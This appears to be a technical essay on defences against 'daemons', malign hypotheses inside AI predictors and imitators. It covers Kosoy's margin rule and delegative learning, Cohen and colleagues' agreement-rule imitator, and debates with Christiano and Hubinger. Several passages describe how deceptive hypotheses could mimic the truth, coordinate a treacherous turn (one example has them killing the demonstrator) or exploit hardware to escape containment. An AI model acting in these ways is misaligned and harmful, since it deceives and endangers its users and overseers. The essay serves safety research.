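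From then on, the bound comes from counting hypotheses. Each survivor weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them can remain. The predictor queries only when both answers have some support, which means that every query eliminates at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis always survives, so the predictor must run out of disagreements after fewer than 2ε/δ more queries. The total is therefore of order

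log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, seven queries bring the surviving weight down to at most 0.01 + 0.99/128, or about 0.018, which is below the simpler limit of 2ε = 0.02. At most 200 hypotheses of weight 0.0001 fit into 0.02, so about 200 further queries are enough. This limit holds for as long as the predictor is in use, even if it answers many millions of questions.

Most of the reduction in queries comes from the margin. With δ = 0.0001, the predictor could start with up to 10,000 hypotheses. If it had to query whenever any two of them disagreed, it might eliminate them one at a time and need 9,999 queries. Under the margin rule, the honest majority can usually outweigh a single hypothesis that disagrees while plenty of weight remains. The predictor starts eliminating hypotheses one at a time only when the remaining weight is comparable to that of the daemons.

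The ratio ε/δ therefore largely determines how burdensome the defence is. If daemons could hold 2 per cent of the prior, the limit on the second phase would double to 400. If ε were smaller than δ, every daemon would weigh less than δ, and the predictor would discard them all before the first round.

Christiano agreed that the argument settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and people who behave deterministically, though he doubted that ε/δ would be small enough in practice. If people act partly at random, a daemon can shift the probabilities slightly without making an outright mistake. In that case he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of ε/δ, to the order of 10,000 in the example. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend easily to random behaviour. Probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, so risks that become negligible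 on each round could add up over time.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy calls this general approach "confidence thresholds". It grew out of her earlier work on agents that learn by acting. Such an agent usually finds out what an action does by trying it, which can be disastrous if the environment contains traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, the agent earns one point per round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns nothing from then on. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot be sure of doing well, because it can only find out by risking the trap.

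Most earlier guarantees avoided the problem, either by assuming that there were no traps or by dividing time into episodes and judging the agent on each one separately, treating the damage from previous episodes as given. Kosoy points out that algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter. This is unacceptable for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, if no simulation is accurate enough to train it in.

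In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any round over to a human advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in each round has at least a minimum chance of taking the best action, but may otherwise be quite poor at the task. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who chooses at random can meet both conditions, so an agent that always delegated might perform badly.

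The agent and the advisor must also have the same actions available. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* compares them to a person pressing keys on a keyboard and an AI pressing the same keys through software. A person and a robot cooking together would not meet this requirement, because moving a human arm and moving a robot arm are different actions.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm runs as follows:

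1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, and for a fixed number of rounds it plans to act in the way that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor would never take this action under one or more of them, the agent delegates the round.
3. It observes the result, along with the advisor's choice if it delegated, and updates the weights.
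4. It discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, in each remaining round it takes any action that passes the check, or delegates if none does.

The agent avoids traps as long as it keeps the true hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so the check blocks every such action. Kosoy shows that if the agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, the probability that it discards the true one is at most η(N − 1) on average. For ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.9 per cent.

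The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. Suppose the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor would ever take a certain action. The hypothesis it is following gives that action at least the minimum probability, another gives it zero probability, and both have a weight of at least η. Whatever the advisor does, the agent expects to learn something about which hypothesis is right. It begins with limited uncertainty, so it can learn in this way only a limited number of times.

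A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent keep implausible hypotheses for longer. Halving η doubles the limit on delegations. Discarding hypotheses at all means that the agent will sometimes act when there is still a small chance that the action is unsafe.

Kosoy proves that with suitable settings the agent delegates rarely and still approaches the best possible performance. If its planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations grows tenfold. The bound on its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, grows a thousandfold, so the bound on its average loss per round falls to a tenth of its previous value. These bounds apply when the environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent has finitely many hypotheses.

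This kind of agent can take an action that it has never seen the advisor take. Kosoy explained in a comment on a draft of *My take* that the agent only needs to be fairly confident that the advisor could take the action in the present situation. It can become that confident by learning which hypothesis is right, without visiting every situation first.

Under this check, a single remaining hypothesis can block an action, however many others allow it, but only if that hypothesis gives the advisor exactly zero chance of taking the action. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen asked what would happen if the real advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of walking into a trap. Kosoy confirmed that the paper's result would then place no limit on the agent's chance of doing the same. She said the result could be extended to advisors who make very rare mistakes. An earlier version of the method already allowed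 for some mistakes, but it made stronger assumptions about how well the advisor performs. In that version, the agent does not see the rewards and has to infer the goal from the advisor's behaviour.

### From traps to daemons

Kosoy connected delegation with daemons in her 2018 research agenda, three years before the margin rule. Her example was the simulation hypothesis described earlier, in which another agent imitates the AI's surroundings on Earth until a pivotal moment.

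An AI that uses delegative reinforcement learning would consider both the hypothesis that it is in a simulation and the true one, that it is on Earth. When it has to make the decision, the two hypotheses predict different actions by the advisor, so the AI delegates to the advisor. The advisor acts as a person on Earth would, and the AI rules out the simulation hypothesis.

Kosoy saw that this could fail if the simulation hypothesis became overwhelmingly more likely than the truth. The weight of the true hypothesis could then fall below η before the pivotal moment, and the algorithm described above would discard the hypothesis that should have blocked the harmful action. The margin rule addresses this by assuming that the truth has a prior weight of at least δ and by never discarding a hypothesis that has made no mistakes. The choice of prior is therefore crucial. In the agenda, Kosoy suggested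 a prior that would count the AI's own source code as a single unit of complexity, so that the hypothesis that the AI is on Earth would be simpler to describe and start with more weight.

The agenda also described daemons that neither delegation nor a margin can stop. Kosoy calls a daemon "Cartesian" if it acts only through the answers that the system is supposed to give. A non-Cartesian daemon might exploit a flaw in the computer it runs on, or affect the outside world through the physical side effects of the computation. It could do either without giving an answer, so a rule about when to answer does not stop it.

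Kosoy's preferred remedy was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The program would run encrypted, with the key kept far away, so that a daemon inside it could not use its surroundings. She warned that this would slow the system greatly, perhaps too much for it to compete with less careful rivals, but in 2021 she still considered it the best available answer.

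### Later work

Kosoy has since approached the same problems in other ways. *My take* describes her "Hippocratic principle" of 2021, which formalises the physician's rule of doing no harm as a requirement for an AI. By 2023 her updated agenda listed eighteen research directions, but included neither confidence thresholds nor delegative reinforcement learning. The closest was a method for avoiding traps by having an agent start from actions it knows to be safe and gradually discover others. Kosoy noted that with a rich set of hypotheses, this method could identify new safe actions only approximately.

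The 2023 agenda also proposed a different way to deal with daemons. The margin rule is meant to limit the influence of malign hypotheses once they are present. The newer proposal is meant to give the AI much the same beliefs as its user, so that it would not believe a simulation hypothesis that the user would reject. This depends on a conjecture, which Kosoy had not proved, that two agents of a certain kind with similar priors and mostly the same evidence will reach similar conclusions.

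Much of Kosoy's other work concerns realizability, on which the margin rule depends. If no hypothesis is true, none is certain to survive, and even a unanimous answer can be wrong. In infra-Bayesianism, the theory she developed with Alex Appel, a hypothesis can make predictions about some things and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might predict that every odd-numbered digit in a sequence is zero and predict nothing about the even-numbered ones. It can be true even if the complete sequence is too complicated for the predictor to model. Her master's thesis analyses how well an agent with such hypotheses can learn to choose between options with uncertain rewards.

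## Agreement: acting only where all plausible hypotheses concur

Kosoy sketched her margin rule for hypotheses that predict one answer with certainty, so a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis. But people's choices vary. An investor who usually sells in a falling market will sometimes hold, and holding once does not refute the hypothesis that they usually sell. The agreement rule allows for this randomness. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a system that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator.

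The imitator learns while it works. On each round either the imitator or the demonstrator acts, and the world responds. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the world restarts after every attempt. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a world that never restarts. One of their examples is a sales representative at a software company, who cannot restart a relationship with a client after a mistake.

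### How the rule works

Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability to every available action after any sequence of past events. On each round, the imitator follows four steps:

1. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to the demonstrator's past choices, then rescales the results to get the posterior. It leaves out the actions that it chose itself.
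2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

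The developers set α between 0 and 1. A smaller α lets more hypotheses into the top set and makes the imitator more cautious. The set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth-ranked hypothesis holds at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

Suppose the imitator has to sell or hold a share, and its top set contains three hypotheses about the investor:

| Hypothesis | Sell | Hold |
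|---|---|---|
| Keen seller | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Moderate seller | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Holder | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest probability | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The imitator sells with probability 0.1, holds with probability 0.1, and asks the investor with probability 0.8. Once the evidence removes the "holder" hypothesis from the top set, the lowest probabilities are 0.8 for selling and 0.1 for holding, so the chance of a query falls to 0.1.

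The "holder" hypothesis can drop out quickly. If all three hypotheses start with equal weight, α is 0.001 and the investor sells on the first three queries, the weights are then in the ratio 0.729 to 0.512 to 0.001. "Holder" has about 0.08 per cent of the total, too little to stay in the set. Telling a keen seller from a moderate one takes far longer. If the investor is a keen seller, the imitator needs roughly 180 more queries on average, or about 1,800 rounds at one query every ten rounds.

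An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three hypotheses. With equal weights, it would hold 40 per cent of the time at the start, although a keen seller holds only 10 per cent of the time. Under the agreement rule, the share is held on 18 per cent of rounds. The imitator itself holds on 10 per cent of rounds. It asks the investor on another 80 per cent, and the investor holds on 10 per cent of those, which adds the other 8 per cent.

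On the same figures, including the dissenting hypothesis "holder" in the top set raises the overall chance of holding from 11 to 18 per cent. A daemon trying to make the imitator hold could not make holding more likely by predicting it confidently, because the imitator uses only the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to an action. The daemon could only make selling less likely and so force a query, after which the investor decides. If the investor then sells, the daemon's weight falls.

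### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove five main results. They assume realizability, meaning here that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the hypotheses. Let w be the prior weight of this true hypothesis and |A| the number of possible actions. Most of the bounds contain the quantity

s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

If the imitator runs forever, the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds is at most s. The sum would be infinite if θ didn't shrink, so the imitator asks less often over time, though it may never stop entirely.

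The proof starts with an average of the top n hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, whose total squared error relative to the truth is at most 6/w + 3. If the averages with and without one more hypothesis are both close to the truth, and the added hypothesis has at least a fraction α of the weight in the larger average, then it must also be close to the truth. Dividing by a share as small as α multiplies the bound on squared error by 1/α², and combining the errors of the two averages multiplies it by 4. Since the top set has up to 1/α members, the total is at most (24/w + 12)/α³. The imitator learns only on the rounds when it queries, which have probability θ, so the bound on squares becomes a bound on cubes.

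The probability that the true hypothesis never leaves the top set is at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this probability is at least 99 per cent.

The imitator converges to the demonstrator. While the truth is in the top set, each action's lowest probability is at most its true probability, so the shortfalls across all actions add up to exactly θ. If the truth always stays in the top set, the expected sum of the cubed shortfalls is at most s/(1 − α/w).

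**Whole histories stay similar.** KL divergence measures how easily an observer could tell from the events which of two processes produced them. Over t rounds, the divergence of the imitator's history from the demonstrator's is at most

s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w),

again provided that the truth stays in the set. The bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per round tends to zero.

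**Unlikely events stay unlikely.** Let p be the probability of some event within t rounds if the demonstrator acts throughout. With the imitator running, the probability that the event happens while the truth is still in the top set is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

As p tends to zero, so does this bound, but only about as fast as 1/(ln 1/p)³.

### Why unlikely events stay unlikely

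The argument behind the last two theorems is simpler than their formulas. Suppose the demonstrator would take an action with probability d. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator takes that action unprompted with probability at most d. It also queries with probability θ, and the demonstrator then takes the action with probability d. The total is at most

d + θd = (1 + θ)d.

In the example with three hypotheses, θ was 0.8 and the chance of holding rose from 10 to 18 per cent, which is exactly this limit. The imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

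The factors multiply over several rounds. If θ stays at 0.1 for ten rounds, a sequence of events can become at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. After a hundred such rounds the limit is almost 14,000 times, so it matters that querying declines.

Cohen and colleagues could not turn this into a simple limit on the ratio because their bound on querying holds only on average. An extremely rare event might happen mainly in histories where querying goes on much longer than usual. The rarer the event, the more strongly it could coincide with long querying, so the final bound is loose.

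The bound gets looser as s grows, and s is enormous for realistic settings. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The first theorem would then permit a query probability of 0.1 on each of nearly five billion billion rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the last theorem keeps an event's probability under the imitator below 1 per cent only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−78,000,000). For a run this short, it is better to use the fact that 1 + θ never exceeds 2. The theorems establish that querying and error eventually decline, but they give no useful estimate of when.

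In the discussion beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the chance of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's own. Cohen thought the algorithm could keep it within that limit but had not proved it, and was 75 per cent confident that the proof technique was at fault.

The paper argues that rare events deserve particular concern. Earlier work assumed a limit to how bad an outcome could be. But if people keep the chance of something at one in a billion, they may have a very good reason, so a rise from that level to 1 per cent is much more worrying than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

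### The travel agency experiment

A small simulation gives a better idea of how often the imitator asks. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features: whether the restaurant has many vegetarian options, has a Michelin star, serves unfamiliar local specialities, and will look good on Instagram. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible probabilities for each of the 12 client-feature pairs, the imitator has 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses.

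On each step, the first client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4, and the other two clients each ask with probability 1/16. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. For example, a client who always insists on a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

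Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation with 20 random seeds. In 32,768 steps, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries, and no client quit. Clients ask for a restaurant on about 12,300 of those steps, so the imitator handled roughly 96 per cent of requests alone.

The theorem on querying explains little of this success. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this experiment, while the number of queries could never have exceeded 32,768. The result on the top set is much more informative, because it limits the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out to at most about five in a billion.

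In one run, the hypotheses in the top set after 1,000 steps gave estimates from 11 to 44 per cent for how often the second client should get a restaurant with a Michelin star and a good look but neither of the other two features. The imitator therefore used 11 per cent and left the rest to queries. This shows that the rule produces caution under ordinary uncertainty, but the simulation included no daemons, and the researchers built the true hypothesis into the set.

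### Imitating a human forecaster

Suppose the demonstrator is a human forecaster and each action is a published forecast. The predictor in Kosoy's A/B model drifted towards B because it learned from outcomes, whereas the imitator learns what the forecaster would announce. If the forecaster announces B on 30 per cent of rounds regardless of the outcomes, the imitator will settle at 30 per cent too, because outcomes are not evidence about the forecaster's habits.

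This also removes the reward for a daemon whose forecast comes true. In the bank example, a daemon gained weight because its forecast of certain failure set off a bank run. Under the agreement rule, the imitator will rarely publish such a forecast if the true model of the forecaster gives that forecast a low probability. If the imitator does publish one and the bank fails, no hypothesis gains weight, because the imitator updates only on what the forecaster chooses. If the imitator instead queries the forecaster, who publishes a calmer forecast, the daemon loses weight.

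The last two theorems extend this protection from the forecasts to their consequences. If a bank run would be very unlikely with the forecaster at work, it should remain unlikely with the imitator. But these theorems require what the paper calls fairness, which means that the world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator must not behave differently depending on who chose earlier actions. The condition would fail if depositors trusted a machine more than a person, or if a company used the imitator to publish to millions of readers when the forecaster had only a few hundred.

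Even when fairness holds, the comparison is with the human forecaster publishing, not with nobody publishing. If the forecaster would honestly predict the bank's failure and so cause it, every accurate hypothesis will agree on the forecast, and the imitator will publish it without asking. A forecaster who learns from outcomes may also drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts over the years, and a good imitator will drift too.

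### Can daemons coordinate?

One dissenting hypothesis in the top set can block an action, so the protection against daemons depends on the true hypothesis staying in that set. Hubinger suggested that daemons could all match the true hypothesis exactly until it dropped out, then act against the user together. No hypothesis left in the top set would disagree, so the imitator would act without asking.

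Another commenter beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described a similar scenario with 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses. One is true, and the others are daemons that behave perfectly until the same moment, when they all choose to kill the demonstrator. If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 hypotheses and almost certainly excludes the true one, so the imitator carries out the killing. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, the set contains every hypothesis, including the true one, which gives the killing a probability of zero and so prevents it.

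Cohen's main reply to Hubinger was that the outcome depends on α. If α is low enough, the truth never leaves the top set, but if it is too high, the daemons will not have to wait long for the truth to leave it. Cohen added that the inverse of the truth's posterior weight does not rise on average. The theorem that the truth usually stays in the top set follows from this.

To see why, take any rival hypothesis and look at its weight relative to the truth. When the demonstrator chooses action a, the ratio changes by the factor r(a)/d(a), where r(a) is the probability that the rival gave to the action and d(a) is its true probability. The average of this factor, over the actions the demonstrator might take, is

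Σ d(a) × r(a)/d(a) = Σ r(a) ≤ 1.

So the ratio of any rival's posterior weight to the truth's does not rise on average. The inverse of the truth's posterior weight is the sum of these ratios, plus 1 for the truth itself, so it does not rise on average either. It starts at 1/w, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity of this kind ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the truth has a posterior weight of at least α and must be in the top set.

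This argument does not depend on the number of daemons or how well they coordinate. A daemon that copies the truth perfectly, as in Hubinger's scenario, has a factor of exactly 1 on every query, so it never gains on the truth. A hypothesis can overtake the truth only through luckier predictions of the demonstrator's random choices, and the limit of α/w already covers such luck.

For the same reason, rare queries need not be a weakness. If daemons predict accurately for years, the imitator may hardly ever query, but when a daemon finally departs from the truth, the disagreement triggers a query. How many queries a large population of daemons could force this way is a separate problem.

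Cohen also doubted that daemons would cooperate, because they act once, cannot influence each other, and would gain from defecting while others waited. Cohen compared them to people who share public fruit trees, where those who pick the fruit slightly early get it and those who wait for it to ripen get none. Hubinger answered that some hypotheses would cooperate anyway and should eventually outcompete the defectors. Another commenter suggested that a daemon might prefer a different daemon's victory to near-certain failure for all of them. Cohen thought that most daemons would see little value in a world shaped by a random other daemon.

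Hubinger's argument seems stronger. If a daemon defects early, while the truth is in the top set, it triggers a query and loses weight, so learning tends to leave the daemons that wait. The defence should therefore rely on a low α rather than on daemons failing to cooperate.

### Choosing α

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. They admit that w is unknown in practice and that they have no general advice on estimating it. A low guess is safe but leads to more querying. If developers keep α at a fixed fraction of w, s grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its program, each extra bit needed to describe the demonstrator makes the bound on querying about sixteen times larger.

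As a partial remedy, the paper suggests letting the demonstrator choose the first N actions and treating the resulting posterior as a new prior. If half of the hypotheses by weight confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth. The truth gains weight much more slowly if each wrong hypothesis makes only one mistake, at a different time from the others. Patient daemons are even harder to remove, because they make no mistakes during this period. At best, the truth's new weight will be its original weight divided by the combined original weight of the truth and the daemons that copy it, so the choice of α depends on how plausible daemons are to begin with.

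Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that simulation hypotheses of the kind Christiano described are not very plausible. The beings in such a hypothesis must choose a world to imitate, and Christiano supposes that they pick an important and exploitable one at random. Cohen and Hutter compare this with the hypothesis that the data simply come from a random important and exploitable world. Both hypotheses must specify the world and where in it the observations come from, but Christiano's must also describe the beings and their scheme. A predictor that favours simplicity should therefore prefer the hypothesis without the beings.

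This is a good reason to expect the honest hypothesis to weigh more, but not to expect any particular ratio of weights. A ten-bit difference in length changes that ratio by a factor of about a thousand, and nobody has measured these lengths.

If α turns out to be too high, a guarantee of accurate imitation may offer little protection. The commenter who described the 10¹⁰ hypotheses pointed out that, after the killing, queries to the dead demonstrator would return no action, so the imitator would learn to do nothing and would formally become an accurate imitation. It would have made its model of the demonstrator true by changing the demonstrator. This counts as a failure only if the imitator is compared with a world in which the demonstrator had acted all along, as in the last two theorems.

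### What imitation gives up

An imitator that converges to the demonstrator will do about as well as the demonstrator. It may be cheaper or faster, but it will not find a better treatment for a disease or make a more accurate forecast than the demonstrator would. It also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. A commenter on Cohen's post objected that if any other method can produce superhuman systems, developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation.

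Kosoy's delegative agents can outperform their advisor, but Kosoy accepted that this requires stronger assumptions. To get her best bounds, developers must know how likely the advisor is to take unsafe actions and how likely the advisor is to take the best action. Cohen noted that setting α requires a guess only about the prior weight of the true hypothesis, not about how often the demonstrator falls into each possible trap.

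Iterated distillation and amplification aims to get more out of imitation by combining many imitators into a team, training a new imitator to copy the team, and repeating. The commenter worried that small errors would accumulate from one stage to the next. Kosoy replied that this amounts to imitation over a longer period, so developers could compensate with a more cautious setting, with limited drawbacks. Cohen expected the bounds for the stages to chain together but to grow. Another participant doubted the scheme on the grounds that people themselves have bad safety properties.

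Cohen and Hutter see the link to human behaviour as an advantage in avoiding extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did, so an AI that caused extinction would be imitating humans very poorly. The argument is less reassuring about harms that people do cause, such as bank runs.

A system that pursues rewards can also be cautious about what it does not know. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable of them. The imitator's use of the lowest probability comes from this agent.

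Developers of language models already combine imitation with the pursuit of reward by training a model to predict text, then improving it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying too far from the original. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that such a penalty does not reliably control the system if the original is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the investor example, the averaging imitator gave holding a probability of 40 per cent because one hypothesis strongly favoured it, so a reward-seeking system could hold often without straying far from the imitator. An imitator that used the lowest probability would give holding only 10 per cent, and would give zero probability to an action that at least one plausible hypothesis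 ruled out.

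## How often the predictor must abstain, and whether abstaining is safe

Under both defences, a daemon that cannot change an answer can still force a query by disagreeing. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which daemons could force an enormous number of queries.

### Christiano's hard case

Suppose a predictor imitates a person who behaves deterministically. It has N equally weighted hypotheses, one true and the rest bad, and it faces N decisions. In one decision, every bad hypothesis predicts the same catastrophic action, and only the true one predicts the correct action. In each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis predicts a wrong action, and all the other hypotheses predict the correct one.

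The predictor cannot distinguish these situations. In each one, a single hypothesis disagrees with all the others and might be the true one, so the predictor has to query. N − 1 queries are always enough, because each eliminates at least one bad hypothesis, but the predictor needs all of them if the catastrophic decision comes last. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the truth. Christiano thought that w could be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person. Cohen agreed that the worst case was this bad but called it "preposterous" as a description of the real world. He argued that, at first, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth should fail on any given observation, so the early queries would eliminate them very quickly.

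Learning theorists already knew how often a predictor might have to abstain in the worst case. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied predictors that must never be wrong but may say "I don't know" and then see the answer. Their simplest algorithm answers only if all the hypotheses that fit its observations so far agree. If it starts with N hypotheses, it abstains at most N − 1 times. In one example, a bar owner predicts whether a fight will break out, knowing that one patron starts fights and another prevents them, but not who they are. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner may have to say "I don't know" up to 379 times.

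For many sets of hypotheses, no algorithm can do better without making mistakes. But Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing even a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. A predictor that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For a million hypotheses, the limit falls from 999,999 with no mistakes to about 1,400 with one (using a slightly better algorithm) and 300 with two. With 20 mistakes, the predictor can follow the majority and never abstain.

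This is a good trade-off if all mistakes are about equally harmful, but in Christiano's case some are far worse than others. A predictor that followed the majority could get every harmless decision right and make its only mistake on the catastrophic one.

Kosoy's margin rule also tolerates mistakes, but only those that daemons did not cause. It limits the number of queries to the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ, where ε is an upper bound on the daemons' total prior weight and δ is a lower bound on the true hypothesis's prior weight. This does not reduce the number of queries in Christiano's case, because the bad hypotheses hold almost all the weight and ε/δ is N − 1. The rule helps when most of the false hypotheses are not daemons. If only 100 of 10,000 equally weighted hypotheses were daemons, ε/δ would be 100 instead of 9,999.

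A predictor may also need to abstain because an input is unlike anything it has learned from. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers a stream in which some inputs are corrupted and the predictor does not know in advance what normal ones look like. For one common type of classifier, the proposed algorithm makes on the order of T^(3*a*) mistakes in T rounds and abstains needlessly on the order of T^(1−*a*) times, where *a* is an adjustable setting. Lowering *a* reduces the bound on mistakes but raises the bound on needless abstentions. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that no algorithm can remove this trade-off entirely.

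### The dispute over ε/δ

Christiano gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Even at a billion queries a second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 40 trillion years. His estimate assumes a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description, so a daemon 100 bits shorter than the honest model would outweigh it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If models of a person are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion of that length, and Christiano thought it would be surprising if the two lengths were closer than that.

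Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the daemon. A daemon has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to betray the user, so removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest model.

Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, just as a few lines of code can generate a million digits of pi. A daemon could therefore work out a detailed model of the person by reasoning, while an honest hypothesis with the model built in would have to include every detail. Cohen thought an honest hypothesis could use the same reasoning. Christiano considered this the crucial step, and pointed out that if it worked, the predictor could rely on the simplest model and would need no further defence. Cohen agreed. He thought the simplest model was probably honest, but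 was working on the defence in case he was wrong.

This weakens Cohen's reason for expecting a small ratio. The defence matters most if honest models are not the simplest, and in that case his argument doesn't limit how much more weight the daemons could have than the honest models.

They also disagreed about how many queries a large ratio would require. Cohen first argued that one query is enough to expose a single daemon, however heavy it is. Christiano answered that if one daemon is 100 bits shorter than the truth, about 2¹⁰⁰ daemons are simpler than the truth, since padding the short one with useless bits produces new daemons. Cohen conceded this but expected many daemons to strike at the same time, because some moments are much more valuable than others. If each query eliminated even 1 per cent of the remaining daemons, about 6,900 queries would eliminate all 2¹⁰⁰. Daemons would have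 to spread out their attempts to exhaust the user's willingness to answer, and Cohen saw no reason for an individual daemon to choose a worse moment for the benefit of the others.

Christiano thought that competent daemons would avoid moments when the predictor was likely to query. If there were a billion daemons and the user would answer only a billion queries, he argued, the user should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. Cohen replied that the user does not have to choose which moments to guard, because the disagreement itself triggers the query. He also cared more about the share of rounds that needed a query than about the total number of queries, so he would count it as a success if daemons merely waited a long time before each attempt.

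Cohen's reply works as long as the predictor keeps track of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the posterior, the agreement rule needs α to be no higher than that, and the top set could then contain up to 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. Christiano raised a similar concern about the margin rule, which could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. A large ratio could therefore make the defences unusable even if daemons rarely forced a query.

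### Simulations and a changed prior

Kosoy first argued that a very large ratio would make AI risk "the least of our troubles". She reasoned that the ratio could be that large only if a malign simulation hypothesis explained our universe far better than ordinary physics did. We would then almost certainly be living in such a simulation, and whoever ran it would probably switch it off after the attack.

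Christiano replied that a program can be an efficient way to make predictions without being a believable account of the world. The simplest good predictor would probably identify the parts of reality that matter for its predictions and focus on them, but that is no reason to think reality works that way.

Kosoy later withdrew her argument. She accepted that a simulation hypothesis could have an advantage in its "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the world the predictor's observations come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor could be in any of 2¹⁵⁰ places, and that 2⁵⁰ of them are suitable for an attack. Ordinary physics needs 150 more bits to pick out the right place. If the simulators imitate only suitable places, the simulation hypothesis needs 50 bits, plus however many it takes to describe the simulators. It is simpler than ordinary physics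 if that description takes fewer than 100 bits. Cohen and Hutter argued, as described in the previous section, that an honest hypothesis can use the same shortcut without the simulators.

Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that the bridge rules no longer give either side an advantage. The new prior generates a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Choose a program at random, giving shorter programs more weight. Its output plays the role of physics.
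2. Choose a number n from a simple distribution with a very high average.
3. Build a random finite automaton with n states, meaning a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states.
4. Pass the program's output through the automaton to get the predicted observations.

The automaton acts as the bridge rule. Every hypothesis gets a large automaton, so needing a shorter bridge rule gives a simulation hypothesis little advantage. The new prior differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor. Kosoy noted that the original problem was also "merely" a constant factor, and constant factors can be very large, such as 2¹⁰⁰.

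Christiano had considered something similar, but found the problem that a hypothesis could describe a giant universe that runs every possible program, then use the free bridge rule to pick out a particular program. Kosoy answered that a random automaton is very unlikely to pick out any particular program. If the program has n bits and the automaton has m states, with m much larger than n, the probability is roughly m⁻ⁿ, while the probability of writing the program directly is about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, these are about 10⁻³⁰⁰ and 10⁻³⁰.

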